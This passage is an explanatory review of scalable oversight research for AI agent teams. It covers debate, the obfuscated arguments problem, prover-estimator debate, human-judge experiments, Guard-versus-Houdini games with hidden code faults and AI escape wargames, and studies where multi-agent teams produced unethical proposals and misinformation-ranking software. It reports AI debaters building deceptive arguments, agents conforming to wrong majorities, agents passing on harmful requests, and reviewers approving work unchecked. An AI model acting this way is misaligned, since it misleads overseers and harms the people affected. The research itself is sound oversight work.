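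Suppose two such machines are connected so that each sends its secret output to the other and both stop at the same time. Each machine counts every message between them once, so their announcements must agree if no secret message arrives from outside. But if six messages pass between them and one arrives from outside, one machine counts seven and announces "odd", while the other counts six and announces "even". Anyone who hears both announcements then knows that a secret message came in. The leak is small, but Brackin and colleagues point out that people can combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

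A single device can fail this way if someone connects it to itself. Anderson describes one that encrypts a secret message by adding random binary digits to it, then publishes the sum and sends the digits out on a separate, secret line. On its own the device is provably secure, since the sum looks random to anyone who lacks the digits. But if an engineer connects the secret line to the device's second secret input, the device adds the digits twice. They cancel out because the addition is binary and without carrying, so the device publishes the secret message.

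Ordinary contracts can't prevent this because, as McLean (1994) explains in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, the standard theory of composition covers only properties that someone can check one run at a time. "No patient in collapse gets a reassuring score" is such a property, because a single bad run disproves it. Secrecy depends on all the runs that could have happened, since an outsider learns nothing from the public messages only if they could equally have accompanied different secret ones. A programmer can therefore destroy secrecy by removing some of a system's possible behaviours, even if everything that remains was permitted before. Average response time is another property that no single run can settle.

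Researchers have found stronger conditions that do survive when machines are connected. Brackin and colleagues show that if every machine in a collection has a property they call restrictiveness, the connected system has it too. In a restrictive machine, a secret input can't change anything that affects later public behaviour. The odd-and-even machine isn't restrictive, because a secret message arriving just before the machine stops will change the announcement it is about to make. Shi, McDermid and Moffett (1993), in *Applying noninterference to composition of systems*, objected that such properties can demand more of each component than necessary. They proposed taking the connections into account through a form of contract suited to secrecy, with conditions on what each component relies on and guarantees.

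Feedback, where a system's output returns to its input, causes much of the trouble. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proved that one standard form of secrecy always survives composition if there is no feedback, but Anderson observes that feedback is pervasive in real systems. The problem extends beyond old military designs. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* (Rafnsson and Sabelfeld) showed that the condition enforced by several practical security tools can fail when two systems run in parallel.

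These theorems concern secrecy, so they don't directly show whether the administrator's alarm is safe, but they do suggest looking for feedback loops. Her eight programs mostly pass data forward, which is the easier case. But once the alarm is running, doctors will treat the patients it flags, and the treatment will change the readings the alarm receives next. Testing any single program on old records would miss that loop.

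### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

So far, whoever divided the work wanted the check to succeed. An AI system that stands to gain from approval might divide it differently.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI models argue in front of a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In one version, one debater splits a claim into parts and the other chooses a part to dispute. They keep splitting the disputed part until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One model writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. They trace the function step by step until they disagree only about which version of a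 library is in use, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

The judge follows a single path through the tree of claims. If each claim has four parts and the tree is five levels deep, she reaches one of 1,024 endpoints. Reaching one endpoint is enough only if the honest debater can steer her to the flaw. Irving and colleagues proved that debate could let a limited judge settle very complex problems, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw.

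Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people arguing about physics problems and found that debaters often couldn't find the mistake in a false argument. A dishonest debater could build the argument so that both sides knew it contained a mistake but neither could say where. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8,051 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 40 and none from 41 to 89. An opponent who knows that 83 is a factor will dispute the second range, and the judge can check the division. Now suppose the number has 617 digits and is the product of two huge primes. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime, but has no known practical way to find its factors. If the dishonest debater again splits the possible factors into two ranges, both debaters know that one range contains a factor, but neither knows which.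 The honest debater can only guess, and must guess again each time the dishonest one splits the chosen range in half. If each half is equally likely, the chance of ten correct guesses in a row is 1 in 1,024.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is far harder than testing for primes. They were more troubled that, for every physics question they had been studying, they could apparently build false arguments that looked just like honest ones.

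Their recipe also works in pure logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false statement F. It picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and claims both A and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true because logicians treat any conditional with a false premise as true. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and the debater doesn't know which. Applying the same trick to both claims gives four claims, one of them false, and ten rounds give 1,024. A judge who checked ten of those at random would have about a 1 percent chance of finding the false one.

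Rejecting every long argument would prevent this, but honest arguments can be long too. A dishonest opponent can claim that a true argument has a flaw somewhere without being able to say where. Whether or not the argument is honest, the judge sees one side vouch for it and the other predict a hidden mistake, and nearly every step she checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano concluded that she can trust an argument this way only if it is short enough for someone to find a single flaw by searching, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws.

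Iterated amplification has the same weakness. In a discussion below the report, one of the researchers explained that the equivalent in amplification is splitting a question into subquestions that include some the model can't answer. People can't always tell a tree of questions with this flaw from a good one without working through the whole tree.

The debaters could avoid having to choose a path by writing out everything, and earlier work by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proved that this can work. For software, though, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of an argument a person could judge may be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

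An agent team can put its supervisor in this position without being dishonest. Suppose the coordinator supports the alarm with 1,024 separate claims, all made sincerely, and one is false. Everyone might conclude from the number of deaths on the ward that the alarm is missing somebody, but almost every spot check would find nothing wrong, so in this case splitting the work does hide the error.

### Betting on where the flaw is

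Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with a protocol, prover-estimator debate, that no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, answers a question and breaks her answer into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, says how likely the answer is to be right, and then how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until a person judges the last one. Alice earns points when she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points when she is wrong.

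Suppose Alice defends a false answer with four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that the answer is false and that each subclaim is 75 percent likely to be true. These estimates are consistent, because together they mean that one of the four is wrong. Alice now has to bet against one of his figures. Suppose she bets that 75 percent is too low for one of the subclaims. She gains 0.25 if it is true, which happens three times in four, and loses 0.75 if it is false. Because she doesn't know which subclaim is false either, she gains nothing on average.

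She also gets a starting reward, which depends on how closely Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. A false answer that Bob rates as unlikely earns her little at the start and, on average, almost nothing afterwards.

An honest Alice can do better. If Bob rates a true answer as unlikely, she follows his largest error down the tree. Eventually he either switches to the truth, contradicting his earlier estimate, or reaches a question that a person decides against him. Because the stakes rise each round, what she wins at that point outweighs anything she lost earlier.

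This works only if Alice knows the correct answer to every subclaim she might have to defend and her argument is stable, which means that small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that two-thirds of published studies found effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4, and a 1 percent error rate in the studies would make the conclusion wrong at most 4 percent of the time. An argument whose 50 steps must all be right has a ρ of 50, so the same error rate could make its conclusion wrong half the time, as in the worst case calculated earlier.

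Stability also determines how quickly training can work. Suppose each claim rests on five subclaims and the tree has five levels. If every claim requires all five to be true, ρ is 5, and developers would need to run roughly 5⁵, or 3,125, debates to get a useful signal. If each claim requires only a majority, and all five subclaims are true, ρ falls to 5/3 and the number of debates to about 13.

Bob has to be able to keep up with Alice. The proof lets him use Alice's strategy as often as he needs, so it doesn't cover cases where Alice has knowledge that Bob can't draw on. The bound on his work also includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each split. That factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so Alice has to split her claims into only a few parts at a time.

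If no stable argument exists, the protocol rewards Alice for neither a true answer nor a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety. The objection is that this leaves much of the original problem unsolved, because Barnes and Christiano wanted to distinguish long, fragile, honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and prover-estimator debate accepts neither. The protocol gives a supervisor protection against being fooled, but it also withholds approval from some sound work.

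How much of a problem this is for the administrator depends on what she wants to establish. Suppose the alarm caught 490 of 500 sepsis patients in a trial and her target was 475. The alarm would fall short only if at least 16 of the recorded catches were mistaken, so ρ is about 31. If it had caught all 500 and she wanted to conclude that it missed nobody, a single mistaken record would overturn the claim, and ρ would be 500. Claims that something never happens are fragile in this way, and many safety requirements take that form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might require machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest. By the same reasoning, the administrator could rely on contracts for what must never happen and on several separate kinds of evidence for how well the alarm performs overall. Three tests on the same 100 patients would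 not count as separate, because they would share the same gap.

A July 2026 revision disclosed that the main theorem in an earlier version was wrong, because the definition of stability used each subclaim's probability given the answers to others, instead of its probability alone. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error. The corrected theorem shows that training would reward a model for answering correctly on almost all questions of a given kind, but not that the judge will reach the right verdict in any particular debate. An administrator who has to decide about one alarm would still rely on the model's general record.

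The last round also depends on human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among their unsolved problems, along with the chance that a debater hides information in its subclaims. If the people who settle the final questions all believe that a missing reading means a healthy patient, training will reward a model for agreeing with them.

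## How well do weaker supervisors do in experiments?

Prover-estimator debate ends with a person judging one small claim, so its value depends on how well people judge. This is hard to test when nobody can tell whether a capable system's work is right, because researchers then can't tell whether the supervisor caught its mistakes.

### Sandwiching

Researchers get around the problem with a design called sandwiching, which puts a model between two groups of people. Non-experts, who can neither do the task nor check it without help, supervise the model. Experts, who can judge the result reliably, only grade it afterwards. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) measures an oversight method by how much worse the model does under non-experts than under experts. To try this with the sepsis alarm, the hospital would let the administrator approve it and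 then ask intensive-care doctors and statisticians to grade what she had approved.

Bowman and colleagues tested the design in 2022. Participants chatted with an unreliable language model while answering exam questions and questions about a long text they had too little time to read. With the model, they did substantially better than either they or the model did alone. The 2022 model was weak enough that people could add a lot.

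By 2026, people had much less to add to a model's answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 people recruited online with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model answered 68.9 percent of the test questions correctly, while the majority answer of several people was right on 49.9 percent. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions, and the model's confidence did little to identify them. Using confidence to choose between the model's answer and the people's raised accuracy to only 69.3 percent.

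Xu and colleagues then showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, for 191 questions on which the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the model's 37.7 percent. But they gained mainly by adopting correct suggestions. When the model's suggestions were wrong, people did not do significantly better than before. This kind of improvement would not help a supervisor catch her agents' mistakes.

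### Splitting the question

Ought, the organisation behind factored cognition, tested the idea on people around 2019, before language models could do much of the work. Participants judged claims about film reviews, with each person seeing only a small part of the argument. The trials were exploratory and did not establish how well the method works on hard questions.

In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI split the task of summarising whole books into smaller steps. A model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, until it had one summary of the book. People could judge each step by reading only the text that went into it, rather than the whole book. Readers who knew the books rated the final summaries as highly as a typical human-written one about 5 percent of the time. But a person checking the summary of chapter three can't know whether a dull detail will matter in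 chapter thirty.

Xu and colleagues ran a newer version on their 191 difficult questions. GPT-5-mini split each question into parts, answered them and rated its confidence in each. People then answered the parts where its confidence was below 80 percent, and the model combined everything into a final answer. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, by 18 on Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard academic questions) and by 10 on factual questions that required searching. These gains were measured on 30 questions or fewer from each source, so their exact size is uncertain.

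On three sets of questions about detecting deception, splitting the question into parts did not help. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model divided each case by conversation topic, so no part covered whether the speaker was being deceptive. People could therefore answer every part correctly without learning anything about the deception. The sepsis coordinator divided the work similarly, assigning one program to each topic and none to what happens to a discarded reading. The experiment therefore supports both answers to the central question, because splitting helped when the answer could be assembled from separate facts but not when it depended on how those facts fitted together.

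### Debate in front of people

In the early experiments on debate, two debaters could read a story and the judge could not. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who read debates between AI models answered 88 percent of questions about such stories correctly, compared with 60 percent for people who had only the questions. The debates also helped weaker AI models that acted as judges. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also using AI judges, extended the work to tasks where debaters had no hidden text to quote. The results on these tasks were mixed, and judges who read a debate often did no better than judges who answered the question without one.

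These studies also compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges are less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. When people played the consultant, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Consultancy is the usual situation outside the laboratory. The administrator, for example, hears from one coordinator describing its own team's work, and no second team argues that the alarm is unsafe.

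The most recent large test with people is by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 non-experts and chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. By design, about half the participants began with a false belief about their subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Neither copy had a text that the participant couldn't see.

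Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read a debate. Among those who questioned a single consultant, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could be due to chance. Debate clearly improved accuracy, but only to a little better than a coin toss. The final nine-point difference between the groups could also be due to chance, because the percentages imply only roughly 90 judges in one group and 80 in the other.

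Several judges did better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' choices by vote, giving more weight to confident judges, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting judges talk to each other after the debate did not improve accuracy. Confident judgements were more often correct. In one pool, 61 percent of all judgements were correct, compared with 74 percent of those made with at least 75 points of confidence out of 100. If the administrator wants colleagues' opinions on a disputed part of the alarm, she should probably collect them separately before any meeting.

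AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 percent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72 to 48 percent. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges discuss their verdicts. On panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer in 16.5 percent of cases and adopted one in 8.6 percent. On panels of different models with different assigned personalities, they gave up a correct answer in 11.1 percent of cases and adopted one in 27.8 percent. Like the agents that gave in to their teammates' requests, the copies sometimes followed the majority even when it was wrong.

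Developers would mainly use debate to train models. A judge's weaknesses matter more in training because a model can learn to exploit them. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 study in which debate training made a model less likely to exploit flaws in its reward, and another in which debaters learned to exploit the judge.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

All these supervisors were weak in general. A company that runs a team of agents may have strong supervisors with narrow knowledge, such as a cardiologist who can rule out heart disease but can't say what illness the patient has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such partial answers.

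Suppose a model chooses among four possible diagnoses for each case, each from a different specialty. For each case, the hospital picks one of the four specialists at random and asks whether the illness belongs to that specialist's field. Usually the answer is no, which rules out one diagnosis. If the model chose the right diagnosis, the specialist never rules it out. If it chose a wrong one, a "no" has a one-in-three chance of ruling out that choice, because three of the four diagnoses are wrong. So if specialists rule out the model's choice in 10 percent of the cases where they answer no, the model must be wrong in about 30 percent of those cases and right in about 70 percent.

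In general, with K options, the estimated accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2),

where q is the share of cases in which the model avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. In the example, q is 0.9 and A is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The estimate is right on average, but each partial answer carries less information than a full one. To match the precision of a given number of full answers, the hospital needs

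1 + (K − 2)/A

times as many partial ones. That is nearly four times as many in the example. For a model that is right 20 percent of the time on questions with 16 options, it is 71 times as many.

Yin and colleagues' tests support this. They estimated a model's accuracy at classifying medical abstracts by type of disease as 68.8 percent from partial answers and 70.4 percent from a smaller set of full answers. For sorting a small set of Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, the estimate from partial answers was 10.8 percent, with a typical error of 16 points, which makes it useless. Combining a few full answers with many partial ones gave the steadiest estimates. They also used partial answers to guide an automatic search for better agent workflows, and the resulting workflows beat ones designed by hand.

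However, no specialists took part. Yin and colleagues generated the partial answers from the known correct ones, so their simulated cardiologist never made a mistake. The method also gives an average over many cases, but the administrator has to decide about a single alarm.

The method also fits her problem badly because it assumes that the fault belongs to exactly one component. Yin and colleagues suggest using it to find software bugs by asking the engineer responsible for each component to confirm that the bug isn't there. In the sepsis team, the engineers responsible for the cleaning and scoring programs could each truthfully report that their program meets its specification, which would rule out every component.

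### How success falls as the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much more capable a system can be than its supervisor before supervision stops working. They had AI models of different strengths play games in which one model, called the Guard, supervises and another, called Houdini, tries to get past it.

They rated the players with Elo scores, the system that chess players use. If the Guard's score at a game is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

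p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Players with equal scores each win half the time, and a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. Each model also has a general score, taken from a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Engels and colleagues proposed that skill at a game depends on general ability in three stages. Skill is flat at first because the model can't play at all, then rises in a straight line, then is flat again once the model plays as well as anyone can. They confirmed this pattern on a simple counting game, then fitted such curves, or straight lines, to four games that resemble oversight.

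The researchers also used the curves to study chains of supervisors, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one. Suppose a Guard has a 200-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, but must supervise a system 500 points more capable, and each point of general ability is worth one point at the game. Supervising directly, the Guard is 300 points behind and succeeds 15 percent of the time. With one model halfway between them, the supervisor is only 50 points behind at each step. Each step succeeds 43 percent of the time, and both succeed 18 percent of the time. Adding a second intermediate model lowers the overall success rate to 16 percent, because three steps have to succeed. If Houdini has the advantage at equal ability, intermediate models lower the chance of success.

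The table gives the predicted success rates when the strongest system is 400 points more capable than the first supervisor and the chain has the best number of steps.

| Game | What the supervisor must do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out, with other villagers, which player is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after reading a debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
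| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played crisis | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is no better than the others in practical terms, since a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The 10 percent result for hidden faults in code is less discouraging than it looks, because the working faults written by stronger models were no harder to detect than those written by weaker models. Stronger models succeeded more often because they were better at writing faults that worked.

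These percentages are poor estimates for a human supervisor. Every player was an AI model, the researchers told one side to win by deceit, and the calculation treats the steps of a chain as independent. The sepsis agents, by contrast, weren't trying to evade oversight. The differences in rates between games are more informative, because they imply that the choice of task can matter as much as the size of the capability gap. Engels and colleagues recommend forms of oversight in which greater capability helps the supervisor a lot and the adversary only a little.

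### Steering the work before it starts

Zhou and colleagues tried to help non-experts before the agents start work. Their method, scalable interactive oversight, starts from a vague request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". A model divides the job into a tree of small decisions. The user answers questions about one decision at a time, mostly by choosing or ranking options, and can also say that they don't care or don't know. After each decision, the model records what it has learned and revises the remaining questions. At the end, it writes a requirements document for the programmers.

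To test it, Zhou and colleagues wrote requirements for 37 cases based on real websites and broke them into short items. They then measured what share of the items appeared in the finished document when the model asked no questions, when it held an ordinary conversation with the user, and when it used the tree.

| Model writing the document | No questions | Conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
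| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

Zhou and colleagues report a headline improvement of 54 percent, which is Gemini's rise from 35.9 to 55.4. Compared with asking no questions, Gemini improved by 19 percent and Claude by less than 4 percent. With two of the three models, an ordinary conversation produced a worse document than no conversation, so chatting with a coordinator won't necessarily help it understand its supervisor.

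In this test, an AI model played the non-expert users. It had the full requirements, so it knew exactly what it wanted. A real administrator hasn't decided what score a patient should get when a reading is missing, because she has never considered it. In the only trial with a real user, one non-expert worked through ten cases, and the documents improved as the person answered more questions.

Even so, the method could help with dangers that preset rules miss. A model with broader knowledge than the administrator's might generate the question "What should a blank reading mean?", which she could answer at once because she used to be a nurse. No experiment has yet measured how often such a model generates important questions.

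### Accepting finished work

Many supervisors see the work only when an agent hands it over. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this handover with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each participant completed six short tasks with a coding agent, which delivered correct code, code that failed the supplied checks, or code that passed them despite a defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

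Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the supplied checks. In 23 cases they did only something general, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 they tested a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed the other two of the 28 defects without a targeted test, one of them by reading and editing the code.

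One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's program ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should come to zero, but rerunning the example or testing with a cancelled charge would not. The tester doesn't need advanced programming skills but has to think of refunds.

Participants rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the cases where they missed the defect, and they were barely more confident when they had fixed it. In Carro and colleagues' debates, by contrast, confident judges were right more often. One possible reason is that a debate presents the judge with an objection, while a row of passed checks does not. Time spent was a better sign than confidence of whether participants had dealt with the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with it and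 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. After participants saw which of their first three solutions had failed, the share of defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. Showing supervisors what they missed may therefore help, though practice may explain part of the rise.

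### One person and a team, over days

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) complain in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. The experiments described so far fit that description. Their questions have known answers, the work takes minutes, and people supervise one model at a time or judge two that argue with each other. Some of the ways supervision fails in these experiments, such as people trusting a passed check, probably also occur with agent teams. The percentages probably don't carry over, because a silent defect in one short function is easier to find than one caused by how two of eight programs interact.

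*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, November 2026) describes a single scientist who directed a team of AI agents at a laboratory in New York for more than 50 active hours over three sessions. The team studied films made of tiny particles. A lead agent passed work to specialist agents that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew live charts. Such an experiment normally needs three human experts. Setting up a basic version used to take about six hours, but took the scientist and the agents around two.

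Luthra and colleagues kept every message and used an AI model to trace who had introduced, caught and fixed each error. The scientist wrote less than 1 percent of the text but made about a third of the decisions. The lead agent introduced more errors than anyone else and caught many of its own. The scientist caught 18 percent of the corrected errors that others had introduced in the first and third sessions, and 8 percent in the second. The lead agent also noticed when the scientist gave a value that was wrong by a factor of ten.

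The scientist often caught errors by looking at charts of the results. In the third session, the team was supposed to be able to measure at points as little as 0.01 millimetres apart. The lead agent had confirmed that setting, but the scientist saw on a chart that the points still lay on a grid of 0.05 millimetres. A specialist agent then found and corrected the faulty code. The administrator could do the same by asking for a chart of past patients' raw blood pressure against their scores. Patients with collapsed blood pressure and reassuring scores would stand out, without her having to read any code.

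The case shows that a person can contribute a good deal to a team of AI agents even when the agents write most of the messages, but it doesn't show that such supervision is reliable. Luthra and colleagues studied only one supervisor, who was an expert in the subject, and made no comparison with a team working without a supervisor. *AI Agents as a Research Team* (2026), which describes a similar arrangement in astronomy, also lacks a comparison, and can't establish how often the team succeeded or how much human intervention it needed.

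The larger gap is that Luthra and colleagues' percentages are shares of only the errors that somebody corrected, so any error that the scientist and all the agents missed isn't in the data. To estimate how many errors a supervisor misses, researchers would have to plant some in a long project, as Dissanayake and colleagues did in short ones. They would need to include errors that arise only when two agents' work is combined.

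## Do well-behaved agents make a well-behaved team?

A supervisor could worry less about errors that arise between agents if well-behaved agents reliably made a well-behaved team. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and follow published principles, and they mostly test each model alone. If the results also held for teams, the administrator could run nine copies of a well-behaved model and expect the same behaviour. In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) drew on research into human groups to argue that working together can lead AI agents to depart from human values. Two studies in 2026 tested this by giving the same jobs to a model working alone and to a team of its copies.

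### One model, alone and in a team

Shen and colleagues, a group based mainly at Anthropic, published the first study in April. They gave 12 jobs to Claude Opus 4.1 and designed each so that doing what was best for the business conflicted with the principles Anthropic trains its models to follow.

Ten of the jobs were consulting proposals, each based on conduct that a US federal agency had acted against. In one, a bank wants to earn more from consumer loans. Its most profitable customers are often poorer households and members of minorities who extend their loans or pay late fees. The agents in the consulting team had roles such as research director or web-search intern and exchanged emails, and a communications director wrote the proposal. The single agent received the list of roles and had to simulate the team's discussion, so that role-playing alone would not explain any difference between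 it and the team.

When Opus 4.1 worked alone on the bank's request, it refused to target vulnerable customers and proposed products that would improve their finances. The team proposed finding areas with household incomes below $45,000, selling loans there with 18-month refinancing cycles, and keeping records to defend the practice to regulators. Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business value and 1.0 for ethics on scales from 0 to 1, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

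AI models graded the proposals, using Anthropic's principles as the standard for ethics. Across the ten consulting jobs, the single agent averaged 2.92 points more than the team on a seven-point ethics scale. The gap arose partly because the single agent refused more often, and a refusal earns top marks for ethics even though it gives the client nothing. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. On a job about selling painkillers, for example, the single agent's proposals averaged 5.16 and the team's 3.42.

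AI graders might simply reward cautious wording, so the researchers also had people rate 74 of the proposals. The raters didn't know who had written each proposal, and judged what would happen if a company carried it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agent's 0.72. Only one online worker rated each proposal, and the ratings agreed only moderately with the AI grades, so they are better evidence that the gap exists than of its exact size.

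The other two jobs were to write software that recommends news articles and software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The researchers ran the finished programs and measured the results, so the scores didn't depend on a grader's opinion. The teams again did better for the business and worse on ethics.

### How a team loses sight of a goal

The transcripts suggest that agents often overlooked the ethics of a job when it was divided among them. In the consulting teams, agents with broad roles raised concerns, but agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, did their part without considering whether the plan was acceptable. Agents usually ignored constraints that the instructions for their subtask didn't mention. An agent working alone saw the whole request and always discussed the ethics.

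One run of the news job shows how far this can go. The software had to pick 50 articles that would attract many views while keeping misinformation below 5 percent. The single agent's program ranked articles by

engagement × (1 − 0.7 × risk),

where risk, from 0 to 1, is how likely the article seems to be misinformation. An article with an engagement score of 100 and a risk of 0.9 drops to 37, while an equally engaging one with a risk of 0.1 keeps 93.

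In the team, one agent wrote documentation that listed minimising misinformation as a goal. Another wrote the ranking formula:

0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence.

If the confidence is 0.8, an article with a misinformation score of 0.9 gets a ranking score of 0.87 and one with a misinformation score of 0.1 gets 0.31, so the false article comes first. The formula would have suited a list of articles for moderators to check, but the program used it to recommend articles. Misinformation made up 88 percent of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20 percent of the single agent's.

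This is the closest real counterpart to the fault in the administrator's alarm. The documentation would have reassured a supervisor, but reading the 50 headlines would probably have revealed the problem. Shen and colleagues write that neither agent could see the other's work, but the programmers shared one set of files, so it seems more likely that neither had a reason to look.

Teams also failed when an agent did notice a problem. In the consulting teams, some agents emailed their concerns to colleagues, who ignored the concerns and left those agents off later emails. The communications director therefore heard mostly from agents who were willing to go ahead. Other agents added a caveat to a harmful suggestion instead of rejecting it, which is probably why the bank's proposal included a plan for satisfying regulators.

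The software teams had a formal approval step, but it didn't help much. In one run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent in charge of ranking to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method but approved the strategy without mentioning the difference. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

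Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents, some with a hierarchy and some without, and found that the gap didn't depend strongly on how the teams were organised. Two agents were enough to produce a gap. Software teams of two, four and eight agents scored about 0.75 to 0.85 for ethics, while single agents scored about 0.95.

### Not every model shows the gap

When Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with a newer model, Opus 4.5, most of the gap between single agents and teams disappeared. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference in ethics scores shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting jobs and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis job. It stayed at 0.14 on the news job, where Opus 4.5 was more careful than Opus 4.1 but single agents and teams improved equally. A few Opus 4.5 teams still wrote proposals with very low ethics scores, on jobs about a car plant and election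 sentiment.

OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap between single agents and teams. GPT-4.1 scored poorly for ethics whether it worked alone or in a team. GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send emails in the right format, so its team results measured little besides competence. OpenAI doesn't train its models on Anthropic's principles, so Shen and colleagues also graded the GPT proposals by OpenAI's published rules. By that standard, single agents outscored teams on only some jobs, including the bank loans, where they led by 1.4 points. The researchers claim only that some realistic jobs produce a gap with some models.

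A team can even behave better than its members. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested six companies' models in pairs, in which one agent received a harmful request and could pass it to the other. Pairs of GPT-5, Qwen or DeepSeek agents carried out such requests more often than the same model did alone. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents did so less often, because a request had to get past two agents that were both inclined to refuse. The comparison isn't quite fair to the pairs, since the researchers pressured the first agent in each pair to deliver, but not the agent working alone. When they removed the pressure, DeepSeek's pairs did much less harm, though still more than DeepSeek alone.

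Models also differ in how readily they give in to other agents. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave models a wrong answer and told them other AI systems had agreed on it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often adopted it or stopped working on the problem, sometimes after finding the right answer in their own reasoning, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. Despite the title, this is mainly evidence of conformity, not of agents leaving a problem to others. Having agents answer separately might reduce conformity, but it wouldn't help when each agent assumes the problem is another's job.

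### A sepsis job with conflicting goals

The second study, which Srinivasan and colleagues published later in 2026, used the same two software jobs with five Claude models. All four researchers had worked on the earlier study and they reused its data, so their results do not independently confirm it. But they looked much more closely at why teams do worse and what helps.

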